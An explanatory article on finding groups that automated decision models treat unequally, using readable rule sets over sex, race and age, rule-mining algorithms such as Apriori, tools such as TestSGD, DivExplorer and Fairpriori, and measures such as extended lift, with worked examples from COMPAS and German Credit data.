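# Readable rule sets that divide a model's inputs into groups, and whether they can expose discrimination

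## What does it mean to divide a model's inputs into groups with rules?

A rule set is a short list of conditions on people's recorded characteristics, such as "male, Hispanic, aged 40 or over", and a person must meet all of them to belong to the group. Researchers who check automated decision systems for unequal treatment use rule sets to pick out a group and compare the system's predictions for that group with its predictions for others. These systems score loan applicants, defendants and job candidates. Anyone can read the rule set, even though many of the systems are neural networks, whose inner workings nobody can simply read.

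A Hispanic man of 52 belongs to the group because he meets all three conditions. A Hispanic man of 39, a white man of 52 and a Hispanic woman of 52 each fail one condition, which is enough to exclude them. The rule set therefore puts everyone the system might assess, including people who appear in no dataset, in exactly one of two groups.

The people outside the group are more varied than the people inside it, though. Those inside share a sex, an ethnicity and an age range. Those outside include teenagers, women of every age and white pensioners, and share only the fact that each fails at least one condition. Comparing the two groups therefore means comparing the people inside with the average of a very mixed group, rather than with a natural counterpart such as non-Hispanic men over 40.

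### The basic terms

A model here is a function that takes a description of a person and returns a prediction, such as "approve" or "refuse". *TESTSGD* (Zhang and Wang, 2022) presents a tool that searches neural networks for unequally treated groups. The tool only needs to be able to feed inputs to the network and look at the outputs. For each task, the tester also labels one prediction as favourable. This label is only a convention and can mislead, because in Zhang and Wang's experiments the "favourable" prediction about criminal defendants is "high risk", which is bad for the defendant.

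A sensitive feature is a recorded characteristic, such as sex, race or age, on which unequal treatment is a legal or moral concern. A condition is a test on one such feature: "sex is male", or "age is at least 40". One condition may let through several values, so "race is Hispanic or other" still counts as a single condition. If the records distinguish five races, a condition can admit any one, two, three or four of them, which already makes 30 possible conditions on race. For age, Zhang and Wang cut the range into ten equal intervals and allow only runs of neighbouring ones. "At least 40 and under 60" qualifies, and "a multiple of 7" doesn't, since no human reader would know what to do with it. (The idea stretches to text as well. There a condition checks for a word from a list of identity terms, and the rule set "gay, taoist" picks out the comments that contain both.)

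The support of a rule set R is the share of records that satisfy it:

support(R) = (records that satisfy every condition in R) ÷ (all records)

If 600 of 10,000 loan files belong to Hispanic men aged 40 or over, the support is 6%. Adding a condition can only lower the support or leave it unchanged.

Statistical parity means equal rates of favourable prediction. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the usual formula,

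P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b),

where Ŷ is the prediction, 1 stands for the favourable one, and a and b are two values of the sensitive feature A. A bank model that approves 40 of 100 women and 400 of 1,000 men satisfies it, although ten times as many men walk away with a loan. Whether the applicants would have repaid plays no part in the formula; other measures, which compare error rates for instance, do take account of that.

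With a rule set, the tester makes the same comparison between people in the group and everyone else. Zhang and Wang illustrate this with a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. Suppose it predicts a high income for 28% of white men aged 40 to 59 and for 10% of everyone else. The gap is 18 percentage points, and the tester decides how large a gap is tolerable.

### Many rule sets, overlapping groups

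A single rule set divides the inputs into two groups. In practice people use several rule sets, and the resulting groups usually overlap. A black woman of 45, for example, belongs to seven groups: "black", "women", "aged 40 or over", the three groups that combine two of these conditions, and the one that combines all three.

Because the groups can overlap, several results in a list may describe the same pattern. Zhang and Wang examined 1,590 rule sets on a set of criminal-justice records. The three with the largest gaps described men aged 40 or over who are Hispanic or of another race, men aged 40 to 59 who are Hispanic or of another race, and Hispanic men aged 50 to 59. A Hispanic man of 55 belongs to all three groups. They look much more like one pattern with slightly different boundaries than three separate discoveries.

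Besides groups defined by conditions joined by "and", Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, use groups defined by a weighted sum. They give each sensitive feature a weight, add up the weighted values, and take everyone above a cutoff. These groups are more flexible but much harder to describe in words. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, mostly use conditions joined by "and", because they want to name the single worst-off group and a weighted sum can lump together parts of several groups. Continuous features such as age must then be divided into bands first, which they consider a small loss because most sensitive features are categorical anyway.

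### Describing a group and imitating a model

Rules have a second use in this field, and people often run the two together.

A surrogate is a simple model trained to mimic a complicated one. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, say its purpose is to let a user reason with the simple model directly instead of querying the original. A surrogate can consist of if-then rules, called surrogate rules. Lakkaraju and Caruana (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, built a surrogate of this kind for a neural network that classified people as "depressed" or "healthy", using the health records of about 33,000 people. Each rule has an outer "if" that marks out a region (patients over 50, say) and an inner "if ... then" that assigns a label within it.

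Such a collection of rules has to give every patient a label. If no rule fits a patient, the patient gets a default label, which is the one the network most often gave to patients in the training data whom no rule fits. If two rules fit, the patient gets the label from the rule that agrees with the network more often. The label can still differ from the network's, so Lakkaraju and Caruana report how often the two agree (the fidelity of the rules).

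The rule "male, Hispanic, aged 40 or over" has no "then" part, so it describes a group without predicting the model's output. The tester uses it to sort people, runs the real model on them, and counts the results. A small sample can make the count inaccurate, but there is no error from imitating the model badly. This helps in a search for discrimination, because surrogate rules, which do imitate the model, could match it on 98% of people and be wrong about the 2% it treats worst.

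However, a rule set that describes a group doesn't explain why the model's predictions differ there, whereas surrogate rules are at least meant to describe how the model works. Even if the model doesn't use sex or race, it may still produce very different results for Hispanic men over 40 because of their incomes or addresses.

Part of the confusion arises because both kinds of work can draw their candidate combinations from the same data-mining algorithms, of which Apriori is the standard one. The rest arises because papers use "rule" and "rule set" differently. Zhang and Wang call each single condition a "rule", and the conditions joined by "and" a "rule set". *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) calls the joined conditions one "rule", and several of these joined by "or" a "rule set", as in "(A and B) or C". *Diverse Rule Sets* (2020)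 uses "rule set" for an entire classifier made of many if-then rules. So when a paper reports a rule set, it helps to check whether it contains a "then" and whether its rules are joined by "or". The "or" matters because if a model disfavours people who are "Hispanic and male, or over 60", the disparity might come entirely from one of those two groups.

### Why single features are not enough

All of this is necessary because comparing men with women, and then one race with another, is not enough, for a simple arithmetic reason.

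Take a bank whose model judges 1,600 applicants. The table gives the number that the model approves in each cell.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 405 of 900 (45%) | 195 of 300 (65%) | 600 of 1,200 (50%) |
| Black | 195 of 300 (65%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| Both races | 600 of 1,200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 800 of 1,600 (50%) |

The model satisfies statistical parity exactly for sex and for race, so an auditor who checks only sex and race separately will pass it. But it refuses 95 of 100 black women. The rule set "black, female", which has a support of 6.25%, reveals the problem because the approval rate is 5% inside the group and 53% outside.

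Approval rates by race and by sex can all stay at 50% because the other groups' approvals offset the shortfall among black women. At the overall rate of 50%, black women would have received 50 approvals, but they received 45 fewer. Black men received 45 more than they would have at that rate, which brings the rate for all black applicants to 50%, and white women also received 45 more, which does the same for women. To keep men and white people at 50%, white men must then have received 45 fewer, which lowers the approval rate for this group of 900 only to 45%.

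Kearns and colleagues named this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to produce the desired totals, though nobody has to intend it here. In their starker example, race and gender divide people into four cells of equal size, and a classifier favours exactly the black men and the white women. The rate of favourable decisions is 50% for each race and each gender, but either 0% or 100% in every cell.

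Checking pairs of features can also miss differences between groups. Suppose there are three yes-or-no features, with all eight combinations equally common, and a model that approves people who have an odd number of "yes" values. Every group defined by one or two of the features has a 50% approval rate, yet the model approves everybody in four of the eight combinations and nobody in the other four. This is a reason to search through combinations instead of checking a list that someone drew up beforehand.

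Toy examples show only that this is possible. For evidence from real systems, Němeček and colleagues cite Buolamwini and Gebru's test of commercial image classifiers, where disparities between combinations of gender and skin tone exceeded the sum of the separate gender and skin-tone disparities. A more recent study of recruitment, *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), reports impact ratios, meaning the lowest group's rate of favourable scores divided by the highest group's. The best of the general-purpose language models it tested had a ratio of 0.809 by race, just above the four-fifths threshold that US employers use as a guide. The worst ratio in the tests across combinations of race and sex was 0.620 ± 0.084.

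Some of that drop was to be expected. The rate for black applicants is an average of the rates for black men and black women, so one of the two must be at or below it. This means that splitting the groups more finely can only lower the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest or leave it unchanged. The ratio for a purpose-built hiring model in the same study also fell, from 0.957 by race to 0.906 by race and sex combined. The evidence is therefore the size of the drop, judged against how few people remain in each group.

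Taken to its extreme, this logic becomes absurd, because any model that makes mistakes is, as Kearns and colleagues note, "unfair" to the group of people it got wrong. Nobody could describe that group without first looking at the mistakes. Limiting the search to simple conditions on sensitive features makes the rules easier to read and also rules out most of these artificial groups.

### Two datasets that keep coming back

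Much of the research tests its methods on the same few collections of records, and two of them need an introduction.

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, on a scale from 1 to 10. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, journalists obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with criminal records to see whom the police arrested again within two years. Their comparison of error rates covers 7,214 defendants. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, warns that local policing practices affect the labels, because they record new arrests rather than new offences. A result "on COMPAS" may also describe a different model trained on these records rather than the commercial tool. Zhang and Wang's findings, for example,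 describe a six-layer network that they trained themselves.

The German Credit data cover 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. Borrowers repaid 700 of them as agreed. The data heavily over-represent bad loans and leave out people whom the bank turned down. The version that most researchers know, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), has a worse defect. According to the corrected edition, the repository's *South German Credit* (2019), single men share a code with women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex from the file. Researchers have kept extracting it anyway. The largest disparity that Zhang and Wang list for these data concerns "women aged 60 to 69", but nobody can tell from the records whether those borrowers were women. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) complain in *Bias Begins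 with Data* that both datasets are still in common use.

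## How does rule mining find candidate groups?

With only a few sensitive features, a tester could check every combination of conditions. Zhang and colleagues, who built TestSGD, count the combinations for two sexes, five races and ten age bands. There are 17 single conditions, 80 pairs (2 × 5 + 2 × 10 + 5 × 10) and 100 triples (2 × 5 × 10), which makes 197 rule sets.

The total rises fast once a condition can allow several values. Five races then give 30 conditions instead of 5 (2⁵ subsets, minus the empty one and the full one), and ten age bands give 54 (all runs of neighbouring bands, minus the full one). The shortcut now gives 3 × 31 × 55 − 1 = 5,114 rule sets.

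Extra features increase the number of possible rule sets more than extra values do, because each feature multiplies the total. One of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues used describes about 2,000 American communities and has ten sensitive features, all percentages. If a tester cuts each feature into ten bands and never joins bands, there are 11¹⁰ − 1 possible rule sets, or nearly 26 billion. But each community fits only 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 of them, so at most about 2 million describe any community at all, and rule mining aims to avoid checking the rest.

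### The Apriori algorithm

Data miners developed Apriori to find goods that shoppers often buy together, and they call such a combination an itemset. Here the "items" are conditions like "sex is female", and Apriori returns every rule set whose support reaches a threshold that the tester has chosen. It works level by level:

1. Count the records that satisfy each single condition, and drop the conditions below the threshold.
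2. Join the survivors into pairs, count again, and drop the rare pairs.
3. Join the surviving pairs into triples, but only where all three pairs inside the triple have survived. Count and drop again.
4. Carry on with longer rule sets until nothing new survives.

Rule mining can safely drop a condition that is too rare, because every rule set that contains it is also too rare. Adding a condition can never raise the support, since everyone who satisfies "black and female" also satisfies "female".

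Take ten loan applicants and a threshold of 30%, which means at least three people.

| Applicant | Sex | Race | Age | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Female | Black | 40 or over | No |
| 2 | Female | Black | 40 or over | No |
| 3 | Female | Black | 40 or over | No |
| 4 | Female | Black | Under 40 | Yes |
| 5 | Female | White | 40 or over | Yes |
| 6 | Male | Black | 40 or over | Yes |
| 7 | Male | White | Under 40 | Yes |
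| 8 | Male | White | Under 40 | No |
| 9 | Male | Hispanic | Under 40 | Yes |
| 10 | Female | Hispanic | Under 40 | Yes |

Rule mining starts with the single conditions. Six people are female, 4 are male, 5 are black, 3 are white, 2 are Hispanic, 5 are under 40, and 5 are 40 or over. Only "Hispanic" falls below the minimum count. Dropping it removes nine rule sets, which are the condition itself and the four pairs and four triples that contain it.

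The six remaining conditions form 12 pairs. Four of these are frequent enough: "female, black", "female, 40 or over" and "black, 40 or over" cover four people each, and "male, under 40" covers three. The other eight pairs cover one or two people each.

Only one triple, "female, black, 40 or over", has all of its pairs among the survivors. It covers three people, so it stays, and the search ends because there are only three features. Apriori has counted 20 of the 35 possible rule sets and kept 11. Skipping 15 counts makes little difference here, but with 26 billion candidates the search is possible only if Apriori can skip enough of them.

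Apriori goes through the records again at every level, which is slow for a large file. FP-growth finds the same groups after reading the file only twice. On the first reading, it counts how many records meet each condition. On the second, it adds each record to a tree, with the most common conditions first, so that records that start with the same conditions share a branch. Applicants 1, 2 and 3 all follow the branch "female, black, 40 or over", which the tree stores once with a count of 3. Applicant 4 shares the first two conditions and then follows a different branch. To find the frequent rule sets that contain "40 or over", the algorithm gathers the branches that lead to it, builds a smaller tree from them and repeats the process on that tree. It never lists candidates that may turn out to be rare.

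It's not quite clear which method Zhang and colleagues use in TestSGD. Their pseudocode builds every combination and then discards the rare ones, which is cruder than Apriori. But Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2024), who present a rival tool in *Fairpriori*, say that TestSGD uses Apriori through an existing Python library. Both methods produce the same groups and differ only in running time. The run on the American communities suggests that the pseudocode is a simplification. That run tested 13,282 rule sets in about eight hours, and no ordinary program could have built 26 billion combinations in that time. The real program must either prune early or limit the number of conditions.

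### Why the search can't prune by disparity

A tester can't safely stop adding conditions to a group just because the model seems to treat that group normally. Pruning by size is safe because adding conditions never makes a group larger, but adding conditions can increase disparity.

Among the ten applicants, the approval rate is 60% overall, 50% for women, 40% for black applicants and 40% for those aged 40 or over. It's 25% for each pair of these conditions and 0% for all three together, so the smallest group has a lower rate than every larger group that contains it. Adding a condition can also bring the rate closer to the overall rate. Men have a rate of 75% and applicants under 40 have 80%, but men under 40 have 67%.

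In the previous section's bank example, the bank approved 50% of women and 50% of black applicants, the same as its overall rate, but only 5% of black women. A search that dropped conditions without a disparity would have dropped both "woman" and "black" at the first level and never tested black women as a group.

Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, in *Looking for Trouble*, found both effects in the COMPAS records. They looked at the false positive rate, which is the share of defendants rated high-risk among those who did not reoffend. It was 8.8% overall and 15.0% for African-American men. For African-American men with more than three prior offences it was 26.7%, and for those with none it was 9.7%, almost back to the overall rate. (Their tool, DivExplorer, accepts conditions on any recorded feature, not only on sensitive ones.)

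They also built an artificial dataset of 50,000 records with ten yes-or-no features, in which the classifier was wrong only where three of the features, a, b and c, all had the same value. Taken one at a time, a, b and c showed almost no disparity, less than features unrelated to the errors showed by chance. Ranking single conditions by disparity and building on the top few would therefore have led a tester away from the problem.

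Some tools prune by disparity anyway. Slice Finder stops adding conditions to a group once the model's performance on it is worse than a set threshold. Pastor, Baralis and de Alfaro (2023), in *A Hierarchical Approach to Anomalous Subgroup Discovery*, tested it on 10,000 artificial points whose errors clustered around one spot in three-dimensional space. With its default settings, it stopped at a group defined by a range on one axis. When they raised that threshold, it used all three axes but returned a group of only 13 points, because Slice Finder has no minimum group size.

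DivExplorer prunes only by size, so it is guaranteed to output every rule set that reaches the support threshold, along with its disparity. It doesn't report groups below the threshold, however large their disparity.

### Cutting continuous features into bands

Apriori needs a fixed list of conditions, so someone has to divide features such as age into bands before the search starts, and the choice of bands can determine which groups the search finds. TestSGD, for example, uses ten equal bands.

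Pastor and colleagues illustrate this with the number of prior offences in the COMPAS records. The false positive rate is 21.9% for defendants with more than three prior offences and 38.4% for those with more than eight, so a tester who uses only the "more than three" band misses the higher rate. Using only "more than eight" makes it hard to combine the band with other attributes, because the resulting groups can be too small. For example, defendants under 27 with more than eight prior offences make up 1% of the records, so a 5% threshold excludes them. Defendants under 27 with more than three make up 5%, and their false positive rate is 37.7%.

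Dividing a feature into finer bands does not by itself hide a disparity. The rate for a wide band is a weighted average of the rates for its parts, so at least one part must be at least as far from the overall rate as the whole band is. But narrow bands admit fewer people, so fewer of them can be combined before the group falls below the minimum support. With unrelated features and a 5% support threshold, a rule set can combine three conditions that each admit 37% of people (0.37³ ≈ 5.1%), but not two that each admit 20% (0.2² = 4%).

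H-DivExplorer, the hierarchical version of DivExplorer, therefore offers the search several widths at once. For each continuous feature it starts from the full range and keeps splitting it in two. Each cut has to leave enough records on both sides (10% of the file in the main experiments), and among the cuts that do, it takes the one with the largest gain:

gain = (n₁ ÷ n) × |f₁ − f| + (n₂ ÷ n) × |f₂ − f|

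Here n is the number of records in the file, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers on each side of the cut, f is the rate in the band before the cut, and f₁ and f₂ are the rates on each side. For prior offences, the first cut separates "three or fewer" from "more than three". The 71% of defendants below the cut have a false positive rate 3 points lower than the overall rate, and the 29% above the cut have a rate 13 points higher, so the gain is 0.71 × 0.03 + 0.29 × 0.13 ≈ 0.06. Further cuts produce the bands 0, 1, 2–3, 4–8, and 9 or more. An ordinary method would keep only these five. H-DivExplorer also keeps the wider bands they were cut from (three or fewer, more than three, and 1–3), which makes eight conditions, and each rule set can use whichever width works best.

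The table shows, for three ways of making the bands, how many percentage points the worst group's false positive rate is above the overall rate of 8.8%.

| Support threshold | Bands made by hand | Tree, narrowest bands only | Tree, all widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.0 | 36.3 | 37.8 |
| 2.5% | 29.2 | 59.0 | 62.1 |
| 1% | 61.8 | 66.2 | 74.5 |

(In their running text, Pastor and colleagues give 74.5 for the 2.5% threshold. Their own table of results has it at 1%, which fits better, because the group has a support of only 2%.)

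The last column had to be at least as high as the one before it, because a search over all widths includes every rule set made of the narrowest bands. Only the size of the difference is informative, and at the 5% threshold it's small. Most of the improvement at that threshold comes from placing the cuts better. The tree chose those places by looking at false positives in the same records, so some of the improvement may come from fitting noise.

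The benefit of mixing widths is clearer on the artificial points. With a 5% threshold and only the narrowest bands, the search could put a condition on just one axis, and the worst group's error rate was 4.5 percentage points above average. With all widths available, the search put a condition on each axis and found a group whose error rate was 22.9 percentage points above average.

For anyone looking for discrimination, the descriptions of the groups matter more than the scores. With the hand-made bands and a 5% threshold, the worst group in the COMPAS records was African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences. With bands of all widths, it was men aged 32 or under with at least four prior offences and at least three days in jail. The second description doesn't mention race, although the tool and the defendants are the same. A reader would ask about race after seeing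 the first result and about criminal history after seeing the second, only because the numbers were divided into different bands. Zhang and colleagues partly avoid this by building rule sets from sensitive features only, so that criminal history can't replace race in the descriptions.

Categories can also be broad or narrow. In census data on incomes in California, most individual job titles were too rare to combine with other attributes at a 5% threshold. When Pastor and colleagues added broader categories such as "managers", the group with the most unusual income was male managers aged 35 or over, who earned $90,200 more than the average person in the data.

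These extra conditions slow the search. To speed it up, H-DivExplorer can combine only conditions that each push the rate in the same direction. On average this made the search between 1.4 and 27.6 times faster, depending on the dataset, and it rarely changed the largest disparity, and then only slightly. But this is still pruning by disparity. Pastor and colleagues apply it to the bands that their trees produce. If somebody applied it to sex and race, it could easily miss the black women in the bank example. If women's approval rate were slightly above average and black applicants' slightly below, the search would never combine the two conditions.

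### Measuring disparity during the search

Once the search has found the frequent groups, the tester still needs to know how the model treats each one. Zhou and colleagues' tool, Fairpriori, collects this information while Apriori is counting, which is faster than going back to the records for every group.

This is possible because many fairness measures are simple fractions. For statistical parity, the numerator is the number of people in the group with a favourable prediction and the denominator is the number of people in the group. For predictive parity, which asks how often positive predictions turn out to be right, the numerator is the number of correct positive predictions and the denominator is the number of all positive predictions. Either way, each record adds 0 or 1 to the numerator and 0 or 1 to the denominator. So Fairpriori keeps three totals for each frequent rule set instead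 of one:

- C, the number of records, which decides whether the group is large enough
- N, the sum of the records' contributions to the numerator
- D, the sum of their contributions to the denominator

The group's score is N ÷ D. After the search, Fairpriori subtracts the whole dataset's score from the group's score. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the model makes a positive prediction for three of four people and is right about two of them, so the overall score is 2/3. Two of the three people with positive predictions are Asian men, and the model is right about one of them. Their score is 1/2, about 17 percentage points below the overall score.

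DivExplorer did much the same three years earlier. It counts each group's "yes", "no" and "not relevant" outcomes while Apriori or FP-growth runs, then calculates the group's rate from those counts. Zhou and colleagues didn't include it in their comparisons, so these don't show whether Fairpriori is faster than DivExplorer.

Two of Fairpriori's four measures also have formulas that don't match their names. "Predictive equality" normally means equal false positive rates, where the denominator is everyone whose true outcome is negative. Zhou and colleagues instead use everyone with a positive *prediction* as the denominator, which makes the score one minus the predictive parity score. Their "equalised opportunities" has the same problem with false negatives.

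By default, Fairpriori looks for rule sets of at most two conditions with a support of at least 50%, so it can't return any group that makes up less than half of the records. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the COMPAS records, and the default settings returned only three groups: men, African-Americans and people aged 25 to 45. After they lowered the threshold to 25%, the list included African-American men, for whom the model predicted a low risk in 36% of cases, compared with 56% overall. African-American women, who make up about 9% of the records, were still missing.

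Zhou and colleagues timed Fairpriori against three other tools on 6,171 COMPAS records and 101,762 hospital records of patients with diabetes. All the runs in this table allowed up to three conditions.

| Other tool | Data | Support threshold | Fairpriori | Other tool's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | COMPAS | 10% | 0.068 s | 330.66 s |
| TestSGD | Diabetes | 90% | 5.60 s | 5.52 s |
| TestSGD | Diabetes | 50% | 5.79 s | 32.91 s |
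| TestSGD | Diabetes | 10% | 28.72 s | 3,518.86 s |
| FairFictPlay | Diabetes | 10% | 27.06 s | 16.66 s |

The largest ratio, nearly 5,000 to 1, is against Themis, a 2017 tool that samples inputs and compares the best-treated combination of features with the worst-treated one. Much of that gap comes from Themis's implementation, which calls a separate script to sample the data for each combination. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that putting everything into one program could make it faster.

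TestSGD's slowness is more justified, because for every rule set it generates at least 1,000 new inputs inside the group and 1,000 outside, and runs the network on all of them. Fairpriori only adds up predictions that the user has already collected. Zhou and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a score computed without sampling has no margin of error. The score is exact for the user's dataset, but that dataset is usually itself a sample of the people the model will be used on.

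FairFictPlay, the program from Kearns and colleagues, was the only one that was clearly faster than Fairpriori, and only in the hardest setting, where Fairpriori had 2,783 groups to score. FairFictPlay searches for one badly treated group, defined by a weighted sum, and returns its members rather than a list of groups. Zhou and colleagues expect Fairpriori to fall further behind as the threshold drops or the rule sets get longer, because the number of groups can grow exponentially. In the runs against TestSGD at the 10% threshold, Fairpriori took 5.66 seconds with one condition, 7.25 with up to two and 28.72 with up to three.

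### How hard the problem is in general

Apriori is fast only when most combinations are rare. Suppose there are 30 unrelated yes-or-no features, and each has the same value in 99% of the records. The rule set that contains all 30 common values then has a support of 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. Every smaller combination of those values has at least that much support, so about a billion rule sets (2³⁰) pass even a 50% threshold.

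Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can always find the worst-treated group in polynomial time, even if it avoids checking every group. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The result holds for groups defined by conditions joined by "and" and for groups defined by weighted sums.

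Their proof uses agnostic learning, in which a learner receives labelled examples and has to find the rule, from a fixed class, that best predicts the labels, even if no rule predicts them well. In the "weak" version that they use, the learner only has to do noticeably better than a coin toss. An audit becomes a learning problem when people's sensitive features are the examples and the model's decisions are the labels. If the model treats a group differently, knowing who belongs to it helps predict the decisions. Conversely, a rule that predicts the decisions better than chance points to a group that the model treats differently.

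The bank example shows the connection. The model approves half of all applicants, so always guessing "approve" is right 50% of the time. Guessing "refuse" for black women and "approve" for everyone else is right for the 95 black women whom the model refuses and the 795 other people whom it approves, or 890 of 1,600 applicants (55.6%). The improvement of 5.6 points is twice the group's share of applicants (6.25%) multiplied by its distance from the overall approval rate (45 points). So, when half of all decisions are favourable, finding the group with the largest product of size and disparity is the same task as finding the best predictor of the model's decisions. Computer scientists have long had strong evidence that this learning task is hard in the worst case, so the same evidence applies to the audit.

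The theorem describes the worst case, which needn't be the usual one. With three or four sensitive features, testers can still check every frequent combination in seconds or minutes. With dozens, they have to rely on shortcuts. Kearns and colleagues point out that standard methods such as logistic regression often do well on learning problems that are hard in theory, and that a method that can learn from a particular dataset can also audit it. They ran FairFictPlay, which uses simple regression in this way, on 18 sensitive features. But *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) objects that such shortcuts offer no guarantee, so a badly treated group may exist even when a shortcut finds none.

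Hsu and colleagues asked whether guarantees become possible if the auditor knows something about how the features are distributed. Learning algorithms for such cases exist, but their guarantees are too loose for the earlier proof. The usual way to tighten them involves reweighting the records, which can destroy the distribution the algorithm depends on. Hsu and colleagues avoid this by fixing the size of the group. Among groups of equal size, the one with the largest disparity is always either the best or the worst predictor of the model's decisions. An auditor can therefore solve one learning problem for each of a series of sizes and keep the most extreme result.

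This method gave the first efficient audit with a guarantee for a class of groups too large to list. It requires features that follow a normal distribution and groups defined by a weighted sum of those features with the cutoff exactly at the average, so that each group contains half the population. For any fixed level of error the auditor accepts, the running time is polynomial in the number of features, but the exponent rises steeply as that level shrinks. If the cutoff may lie anywhere, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell whether a badly treated group exists, even with normally distributed features. This result assumes that learning with errors, a problem on which much modern cryptography rests, is as hard as cryptographers believe.

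This is still far from handling a group such as "male, Hispanic, aged 40 or over", because sex and race don't follow a normal distribution and few interesting groups contain exactly half the population. Hsu and colleagues say that conditions joined by "and" are more natural for an audit, but leave them to future work. They suspect a better guarantee may be possible for such conditions, since they can describe fewer groups than weighted sums can.

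## How is unequal treatment of a group measured?

Once a search has listed its groups, a tester needs a number for how badly each one fares. Researchers developed such numbers before they turned to neural networks. *Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) started from rules mined from past decisions, such as those in a bank's file of loan applications. *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010) extended the method. The method uses only the records, so it works the same way whether people or software made the decisions.

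### Extended lift

Their rules have the form

A, B → C

where A is a protected group (black applicants, say), B is the context in which the comparison takes place (applicants from New York) and C is the decision, usually a refusal. The context matters because a bank could treat men and women alike overall and still make it very hard for older women to get a car loan.

The confidence of a rule is the share of records that satisfy the "then" part among those that satisfy the "if" part. Extended lift measures how much the confidence rises when the protected group joins the "if" part:

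extended lift = confidence(A, B → C) ÷ confidence(B → C)

In Ruggieri and colleagues' example, 25% of all applicants from New York get a bad credit rating, but 75% of black applicants from New York do. The extended lift is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3.

Dividing a group's share of the bad ratings by its share of all applicants gives the same number. If black people made up 20% of the New York applicants, they would make up 60% of those with a bad rating, which is again three times as much. Ruggieri and colleagues point out that this form connects the measure to a principle in discrimination law that concerns whether a group is over-represented among the people who miss out on a benefit.

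The analyst then chooses a threshold, α. A rule with an extended lift below α is "α-protective", and a rule at or above it is "α-discriminatory". Ruggieri and colleagues describe α as the boundary between lawful and unlawful treatment and use 3 in their examples, but the method does not determine its value. Hajian (2013), in *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining*, applied the same idea to cleaning training data and tried values from 1.2 to 1.7.

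It's hard to see how one value of α could suit every context, because the maximum possible extended lift depends on the overall refusal rate. No group's refusal rate can exceed 100%, so if a bank refuses half of all applicants, no group can have a lift above 2. The bank in the first section refused 95% of black women and 50% of applicants overall, which is a lift of 1.9. With α = 3, this bank would pass even if it refused every black woman who applied.

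When refusals are rare, the choice of outcome matters more. In one context in the German Credit data (people without a checking account who want to buy a used car), 96.3% of borrowers have good credit, compared with 84.6% of the women who are not single, a seemingly mild lift of 0.88. The shares with bad credit are 3.7% and 15.4%, a lift of 4.15. Ruggieri and colleagues therefore define "strong α-protection", which uses the larger of the two lifts. In the bank example, the larger lift is still only 1.9, for refusals, because the lift for approvals is 0.1.

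### The German Credit experiments

To test the method, Ruggieri and colleagues marked four groups in the German Credit data as potentially disadvantaged: women who are not single, people over about 52, foreign workers, and people who are unemployed or unskilled non-residents. With a minimum support of 1%, they found 1.45 million rules that mention at least one of these groups, and with a minimum of 0.3% they found 20 million.

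The table shows five of the rules they report. The last column counts the people in the group who had bad credit.

| Group and context | Bad credit in group | Bad credit in context | Extended lift | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-single women; savings unknown | 27% | 18% | 1.52 | 13 |
| Non-single women; skilled job, own real estate, employed 1–4 years | 48% | 20% | 2.39 | 11 |
| Over 52; employed 1–4 years, two existing loans | 100% | 28% | 3.60 | 5 |
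| Non-single women over 52; buying a used car | 100% | 17% | 6.06 | 3 |
| Over 52; employed 1–4 years, large savings | 100% | 11% | 9 | 2 |

The lift of 9 comes from a context of 18 people, two of whom had bad credit, and both happened to be over 52.

A more serious problem than the small numbers is that Ruggieri and colleagues treat "bad credit" as the bank's decision, when the labels record whether borrowers repaid. A lift of 3.6 therefore means that older borrowers in that context more often failed to repay, which is not evidence that the bank treated them worse. Since the code for "non-single women" also covers single men, three of the five rows may not be about women at all. The experiments can't show that this bank discriminated, though they do show that the search can handle millions of rules.

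Ruggieri and colleagues also ran the search in the other direction, to look for favouritism. When they marked single men and people aged 42 to 52, high lifts for bad credit became rarer and high lifts for good credit slightly more common. They also found favourable rules for the original groups. Non-single women who had recently started a job and had no known property or guarantor all had good credit, a rate 2.14 times that of their context (five people again). They suggest that a rule like this might reflect affirmative action. The same lift could result from unfair favouritism or from a lawful policy to help a disadvantaged group.

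### Four measures from one table

Extended lift is only one way to compare refusal rates. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2009), in *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records*, define a whole family of measures on a table with four cells. For the black women in the bank example, the table looks like this:

| | Refused | Approved | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 95 | 5 | p₁ = 95% |
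| Everyone else | 705 | 795 | p₂ = 47% |

Four of the measures compare p₁ with p₂:

| Measure | Formula | Black women |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | p₁ − p₂ | 0.48 |
| Risk ratio | p₁ ÷ p₂ | 2.02 |
| Relative chance | (1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₂) | 0.09 |
| Odds ratio | [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂)] | 21.4 |

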